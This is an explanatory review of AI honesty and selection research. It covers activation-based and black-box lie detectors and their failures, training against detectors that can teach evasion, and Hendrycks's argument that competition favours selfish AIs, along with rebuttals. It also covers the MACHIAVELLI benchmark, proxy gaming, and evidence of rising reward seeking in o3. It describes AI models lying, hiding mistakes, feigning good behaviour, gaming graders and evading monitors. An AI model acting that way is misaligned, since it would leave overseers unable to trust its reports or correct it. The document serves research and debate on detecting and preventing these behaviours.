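To find a direction for honesty, the researchers give the model the same statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They record the activations as the model processes each word and subtract one set from the other, which cancels out much of what the two runs share, such as the topic and the wording. They then apply principal component analysis to the differences to find the direction along which they vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

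To analyze a new text, the researchers project the model's activations onto this direction, which gives a score for each word. Using these scores, they could distinguish honest from dishonest instructions more than 90% of the time on held-out examples. This is a modest test because the model was explicitly told whether to lie, as in the examples used to find the direction.

To test something closer to real lying, the researchers told a model to play a student who had secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. The model admitted to a D−, but when told that it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the dishonesty score rose. The score also rose on phrases where the model was only considering the consequences of a lie. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" even though the model was saying it would not do so. Both detectors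 seem to respond partly to the subject of a sentence, not only to the model's intent. The researchers left a full evaluation to later work, so the evidence for lie detection here is mainly a set of striking examples.

The researchers had stronger evidence that they could change a model's behaviour. When they subtracted the honesty direction, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain said the highest mountain was in the United States. When they added the direction, a model that had been told to lie told the truth. They also tested two more elaborate methods on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. One computes a new direction for every input by running the model with instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, which takes more than three times as much computing. The other trains a small set of extra weights to produce a similar shift, which adds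 almost no computing when the model is in use.

| Method | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Add a fixed direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Train extra weights | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| New direction for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Ask the model to rate each answer's truth | 32.2% | 50.3% |
| Read the truth direction, best of three example sets | 58.9% | 54.2% |

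The paper's headline result was a gain of 18.1 points on the 13B model. Zou and colleagues concluded that the low standard scores were largely due to dishonesty, and that models "knowingly" chose answers that contradicted their internal concept of truth. The results only partly support this. Standard scoring picks the answer the model finds most likely as text, and common misconceptions are very likely text. When the researchers asked the 13B model how true each answer was, it scored 50.3%, close to the best result from reading its activations, so it was hardly concealing its judgement. The 7B model is better evidence of dishonesty, since asking it barely helped while reading its activations nearly doubled its score. The researchers also concluded that larger models represent truth better, but when they read the models' activations, the 13B model scored lower than the 7B one, and only the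 70B model scored higher than both.

### Top-down and bottom-up

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, classifies representation engineering as a top-down approach because researchers start from a concept and look for signs of it across the whole network. In the GPT-2 study in issue 8 of the ML Safety Newsletter, researchers worked from the bottom up, starting with individual parts of the network.

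Zou and colleagues argued that bottom-up work requires too much manual effort, and that circuits probably cannot fully explain a network even in principle. They pointed to experiments in which networks kept working after researchers had removed whole layers, which would be surprising if each computation depended on a fixed chain of parts. The clearest advantage of their approach is speed. A few dozen examples yield a direction for honesty, while nobody has a circuit diagram of honesty. But a direction does not explain how a model comes to lie, and without such an explanation, researchers will find it hard to predict when the direction will stop working. A mechanism might explain failures like the "use the gun" result.

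The tuned lens, which led issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter, shows how a model's answer develops from layer to layer. Researchers fit a simple adjustment for each layer that turns its activations into a prediction of the next word, as if the model had to answer at that point. This shows them which layers contribute most to the final answer. Burns and colleagues had found a hint that differences between layers matter for honesty. With the misleading prompts, their probe stayed accurate on UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the question, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, the part that produces the answer.

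### Asking unrelated questions

All these methods need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a detector that needs only the model's answers. They counted a false answer as a lie if the same model answered correctly under ordinary conditions, which excludes honest mistakes.

The detector works by asking the model 48 fixed, unrelated yes-no questions after a suspected lie, resetting the conversation after each one. Some are about lying, some are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and others have no right answer, including one in an invented language. A simple statistical classifier turns the 48 answers into a probability that the model lied. Asking "Did you just lie?" does not work, since GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying.

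The researchers trained the classifier only on lies they had told GPT-3.5 to produce. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.99 on new topics and did well on most versions of other models that the researchers had trained to lie. On role-plays where a model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, it scored 0.76. On sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken guess, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised that to 0.74.

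Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the detector's output closely followed how likely the model was to lie next. It raised false alarms when a prompt had made the model likely to lie but no lie had yet occurred, and it missed lies when the model was then instructed to be truthful from that point on. It therefore seems to detect a model's tendency to lie more than individual lies. That works well if the model lies about most things, but badly if it tells one strategic lie and is honest about everything else.

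### Lie detectors in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that later methods would also confuse a model's own knowledge with that of a character it was playing. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), using 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tried failed, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. A probe can look accurate if a test pairs lies with one kind of prompt and truths with another, because it can then learn to recognise the prompt.

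In *Did you lie?* (2026), Alan Cooney of the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 open models that he had prompted to lie and 13 models trained to lie. He checked in the trained models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. All four detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. The three that relied on activations or answer probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on prompted lies but 50% to 65% on the trained liars, where 50% is chance. The fourth, a model that reads the written reasoning, stayed at 82%, but partly because Cooney had chosen trained liars whose reasoning revealed their lies. He concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

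More training data of the usual kind may not be enough to make lie detectors generalize. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained language models to spot lies (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026), but on unfamiliar kinds of lie these models barely beat models given only instructions. Larger models given only instructions often did better. EleutherAI, which took part in a 19-team lie-detection contest in July 2026, still described the subject as a very new field.

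Activation methods have been more useful in practice against misuse. In 2024 Zou and other researchers introduced circuit breakers, a training method that redirects activations leading towards harmful output into ones from which the model cannot usefully continue. Other researchers disputed whether this worked better than a simple probe that reads the activations and stops the reply. A probe is easier to add and replace, but the developer has to run it alongside the model. A circuit breaker is built into the weights, so it remains when someone downloads them. By early 2026 developers had deployed probes in frontier models. Recognising a dangerous request is easier than detecting a lie, because people can label requests as dangerous but cannot directly label what a model believes.

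### Training for honesty

A developer with a lie detector will be tempted to train the model against it by rewarding answers that pass. The model may then become honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. CAIS had raised a version of this problem in issue 7, noting that advanced models might adapt to a detection method they knew about.

Cundy and Gleave tested the idea in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Careful but expensive reviewers check a small share of a model's answers, and the researchers train a detector on the results. The detector then screens the remaining answers and sends suspicious ones to the careful reviewers. Cheaper reviewers judge the rest. They prefer a deceptive answer if they do not notice the deception, so the model is rewarded for lies that the detector misses.

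FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), gives three conditions under which this training reduced deception. The detector has to catch a high share of lies, the model has to learn from existing answers instead of generating new ones as it trains, and a strong penalty has to keep it close to its original behaviour. The last two conditions limit the model's chances to find lies that the detector misses. They also limit how much training can change the model, which a developer trying to improve a product may not accept.

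FAR.AI followed this up in June 2026 with *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Undetected deception fell as models grew, especially with detectors that caught most lies, which is encouraging because the method is meant for more powerful systems. But false alarms rose substantially when the detector's training examples differed from the model's training data. In *The Deception Problem*, FAR.AI also warned that models can learn to evade detectors that read their activations.

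Issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter, from March 2026, covered a different approach, in which developers train models to confess. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that report only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward, so training gives it less incentive to hide one. The developer still needs some way to check confessions during training, and the model may learn to confess only what its grader can verify.

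## Natural selection, reward seeking and the case for restraint

Even a reliable lie detector would catch an AI only when its statements contradict what it internally represents as true. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) pointed out that people deceive others more easily once they have deceived themselves, and warned that AIs could evolve to do the same. The paper's larger argument, which CAIS summarised in issue 9, is that competition among companies and armies will act on AIs much as natural selection acts on animals, and that the AIs that spread most widely will tend to serve humans badly.

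### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. **AI systems vary.** Many will exist at once, with different goals and abilities, because a bank and an army want different things from them.
2. **Traits persist.** Developers copy, adjust or imitate earlier systems. Even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse designs and data.
3. **Some systems spread more than others.** Users adopt the ones that are cheap, accurate or hard to switch off.
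4. **Competition rewards selfish traits.** An AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the instruction "don't break the law". It will sometimes earn its owner more, and rivals will copy it.

The first three are the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Hendrycks justified them with the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the equation is

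change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is an individual's trait and w is the number of copies it leaves. Suppose half of a company's AI agents hide their mistakes (z = 1) and half report them (z = 0). Customers prefer agents that seem never to fail, so each hider leaves 1.2 copies on average and each reporter 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average w is 1, so the share of hiders rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. The calculation does not depend on DNA, or on who chooses which agents to copy.

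Many things meet these conditions, including the musical genres, car designs and legal systems in Hendrycks's table of examples. He did not suggest that any of those will displace humanity, so the danger depends on the fourth premise and on how strong the selection is. He expected strong selection if AIs adapt quickly, differ widely and face intense economic or military competition.

By "selfish" he meant behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends it. This includes an AI that feigns good behaviour until it is powerful, one that people grow too fond of to delete, and one that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which issue 10 covered, adds AIs that become entangled in power grids. AIs that help one another but not humans also count. The definition is broad enough to include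 a spreadsheet that puts clerks out of work, so the plentiful evidence of automation should not make anyone more confident that AIs will resist being shut down.

Hendrycks contrasted his account with the older picture of one system seizing power. In that picture, a flaw in training gives a very capable AI the wrong goal, and it pursues resources and self-preservation because they help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Hendrycks instead imagined humans gradually losing control to many AIs, which could happen without a flaw in any particular training run. An AI with the sole goal of making paperclips, the standard older example, would probably lose out to competitors without such a narrow goal. Aligning a single AI is also less useful in his account, because somebody else can build a less scrupulous one that outcompetes it.

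Hendrycks proposed several countermeasures. Developers could give an AI a "moral parliament", a simulated debate in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use other AIs to inspect a network's inner workings. Groups of cooperating AIs could restrain any one that sought power, though they might also collude against humans. Hendrycks admitted that every measure had flaws and recommended using many together. He also urged governments and companies to cooperate to remove competitive pressure, and advised against giving AIs rights for several decades. He advised against building AIs that can suffer, presumably because withholding rights would be hard to defend if AIs came to deserve them.

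The Center for AI Safety summarised the paper's argument accurately in a paragraph, but did not define "selfish" or raise an objection. The editors often noted the limits of other people's papers, and they had more reason to do so with this one, which their own director wrote, than with most.

### Wolves and dogs

Issue 9 also asked readers to tell philosophers about a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The most detailed reply to Hendrycks, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, later appeared in a special issue of that journal on the same subject, according to Boudry's forum post *The Selfish Machine*. Boudry wrote that Friederich was much more worried about AI than he was.

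In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but objected that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders favoured those traits and stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders get whatever traits they select for. Boudry and Friederich argued that Hendrycks used Lewontin's broad definition to show that natural selection will apply to AIs, then drew conclusions that follow only from blind selection.

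Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs are. An army could breed lethal AIs on purpose, but the danger would then come from what the army wanted.

Competition between breeders is a harder case, because companies in a race may produce something none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answered with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous industries that became safer while companies competed. Hendrycks had also used aviation, but as a case for regulation, noting that deaths in commercial aviation in the United States had fallen by 95% in twenty years. The two uses are compatible, because Boudry and Friederich said that competition improves safety only if customers,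 regulators and courts punish danger. They also conceded that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand it less well.

Hendrycks had anticipated the breeding objection in an appendix. He argued that the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little when competition determines the breeder's choices. A developer who selects only harmless AIs may lose to one who does not. Once businesses depend on an AI, they may no longer be able to withdraw it. Selection also works poorly against traits that appear only when nobody is watching. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations, but it persists partly because aggressive people behave well when they might be caught.

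Boudry and Friederich found this last point close to circular, since an AI that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish. For a Darwinian explanation to work, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. It is fair to ask how that would happen, and Hendrycks did not explain it.

The dispute is over the fourth premise, whether competition rewards selfish traits when humans do the selecting. Dog breeders can see a dog bite and may be bitten themselves, and airline passengers are likewise harmed by a crash. Buyers of AI may lack both advantages. A company may not notice that its AI agent conceals mistakes, and may not mind if the mistakes harm somebody else. The domestication argument is therefore strong only for traits that customers can observe and suffer from. Hendrycks's argument is strong only for the other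 traits, so he has a better case for expecting deceptive or harmful products than for expecting AIs with an instinct for domination.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a mathematical model of a related case, in which humans keep or discard deployed copies of an agent. In each round, every copy faces the same situation and chooses between a task and a second objective. Humans reward the task with probability p, and a family of copies that all make the unrewarded choice dies out. Suppose a share f of the copies chooses the task, and only copies that make the rewarded choice survive, each leaving the same number of successors. The family's long-run growth rate is then, apart from a constant,

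p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = p. If humans reward the task 70% of the time, the fastest-growing family performs it 70% of the time. Selection of this kind copies human approval, including its errors, and does not favour selfishness for its own sake.

Both sides expect selfish and dangerous AIs to emerge if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power. Boudry and Friederich added that very intelligent AIs would probably plan their own development instead of evolving blindly. But planning may not be enough. Hendrycks gave the example of fishers who all foresee the collapse of a fishery and still overfish, because none of them can prevent it alone. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry called Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and said that instrumental convergence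 rested on more contested assumptions.

### Ruthlessness in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, another main item in issue 9, tests whether pursuing a reward makes an agent behave badly. Alexander Pan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, assembled 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. An agent reads a scene, picks one of the available actions and earns points for achievements in the story. The researchers produced millions of labels, largely with a language model, that record whether each scene involves deception, betrayal, theft or spying, how much power the agent gains and how much harm it does to others.

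The researchers compared agents trained by trial and error to maximise points with language models that simply read the scene and chose an action. The reward-trained agents scored more points and did more harm. To restrain them, the researchers added an artificial conscience, a model that marks down actions it classifies as immoral. They instructed the language models to behave ethically. Both measures reduced bad behaviour but usually also lowered scores, and the Center for AI Safety reported that there was "still ample room for improvement".

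This supports the fourth premise only in part. The trade-off between points and ethics comes from the games' writers, who decided which achievements to reward, and stories about intrigue tend to reward intrigue. A set of games about nursing might give the opposite result. The benchmark shows that an agent trained only on points will learn whatever conduct earns them. The effect of the conscience also supports Boudry and Friederich, since a developer who could see the bad conduct was able to select against some of it.

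### Too much selection on a proxy

Developers usually can't see everything they care about, so they train a second model to predict human ratings and select for high predicted ratings. This invites proxy gaming. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit the same three targets. It got a high score but crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race.

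In issue 8, CAIS covered an attempt to measure how this failure grows as selection gets stronger. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI treated one reward model as the true measure of quality and trained others to imitate it. They then selected replies using the imitations and scored those replies with the original.

They measured the strength of selection by how far it had moved the model from its starting behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, this compares the probability that the new model gives it with the probability that the old one gave it, takes the logarithm of the ratio and averages over the new model's replies. If the two models behave identically, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the old model chose evenly between two replies and the new one always gives the first, the ratio is 2 and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.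 Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the researchers found that these formulas fit the true score, counted from the starting model's score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The values of α and β differ by method.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of selection. The model writes n replies, and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.

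| Replies to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from six replies gets about three-quarters of the possible benefit. Beyond 147, adding more replies makes the result worse, and with 24 million the chosen reply is no better than one picked at random. The proxy's rating keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that rating would not see that quality had peaked. In reinforcement learning, the penalty contains log d instead of d, so it grows more slowly, but training also tends to move the model much further from where it started.

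The "true" judge was a model, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgement. The general pattern is still the best quantitative support in the 2023 issues for worrying about selection by well-meaning people. If their measure is slightly faulty, mild selection gives good results but intense selection gives bad ones, even if no candidate is selfish and nobody has lost control.

### Reward seeking in 2026

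By 2026 researchers could ask whether strong selection also changes what a model aims at. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguished reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking, the usual name for proxy gaming during training, means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward seeking means working out what would earn reward and acting on it. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by not cheating on a coding test because a grader would probably notice.

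Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader's preferences and one that follows the user's behave identically whenever those preferences agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership have different preferences. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows how much the model follows the grader.

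The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

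The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's rate was already close to the 87% figure before it had seen any documents, so by default it acted as though graders rewarded completion. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

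The results have limits. Some models recognised the conflict as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum user's course project, tried the method on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One person's project on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward seekers.

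Several researchers have since tried to explain when it does, and some use Hendrycks's equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to training itself, with reward in place of fitness. In a simple simulation that rewarded actions for their quality, a separate trait spread when it tended to accompany good actions and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones. Similarly, dog breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs with breathing trouble.

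Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, proposes a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely, because guessing what the grader will score highly can earn reward on every kind of coding problem, while a trick for one kind earns reward only on that kind. In the model, reward seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided training is diverse enough.

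These experiments involve selection among behaviours during one model's training, whereas Hendrycks's argument concerns selection among competing AIs that companies and armies adopt, copy and discard. Reward seeking also differs from selfishness in his sense, because serving a grader does not in itself help a model spread. The o3 result does support his reply to the breeding objection, since a tendency nobody had asked for grew even though OpenAI controlled every step of the training. A breeder could also miss reward seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what a safety test rewards will pass it.

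Developers have also made some progress in training models to have better traits. In 2026 OpenAI reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, with broad improvements on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model but got much weaker results on other models, which they attributed mainly to their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. Punishing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat undetectably. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, instead let the model learn from detected cheating, but only in a set of parameters that they removed afterwards. This could prevent even cheating that their monitors had missed, though they had tried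 it only on small models with simple monitors.

### Checking a rival's training runs

If competition drives the selection, the most direct remedy is for competitors to agree on limits. A company that trains cautiously will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Yonadav Shavit's proposal for verifying large training runs, covered in issue 9, was meant to provide that evidence.

As the first section described, chips would periodically log their memory, and developers would have to prove that permitted training had produced the logs. Shavit built on "proof of learning", a method for showing that a record of a training run leads to the finished model. An inspector would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match their logs to a declared run. Large undeclared runs would be much easier to catch than small ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least one chip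 with traces of such a run, the inspector would need to sample about 300 chips if 1% of the company's chips held traces, but only about 29 if 10% did.

The Center for AI Safety said that the paper estimated how much logging and monitoring would be needed to catch training runs of various sizes, but the Center quoted none of the estimates, so readers could not judge the burden. Chip makers would have to build in the logging, developers would have to store records and reproduce parts of their training on request, and inspectors would need access to data centres. Chips already sold without the feature would need another kind of check.

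An inspector could confirm that a developer had used the training method it declared, but could not judge whether that method was safe without the missing safety standard. The o3 experiment shows how hard such a standard would be to write, because the developer could have documented every step of the run accurately without knowing that reward seeking was increasing. The scheme also covers only training, while much of the selection that worried Hendrycks happens later, when customers choose one agent over another, loosen its constraints and come to depend on it.
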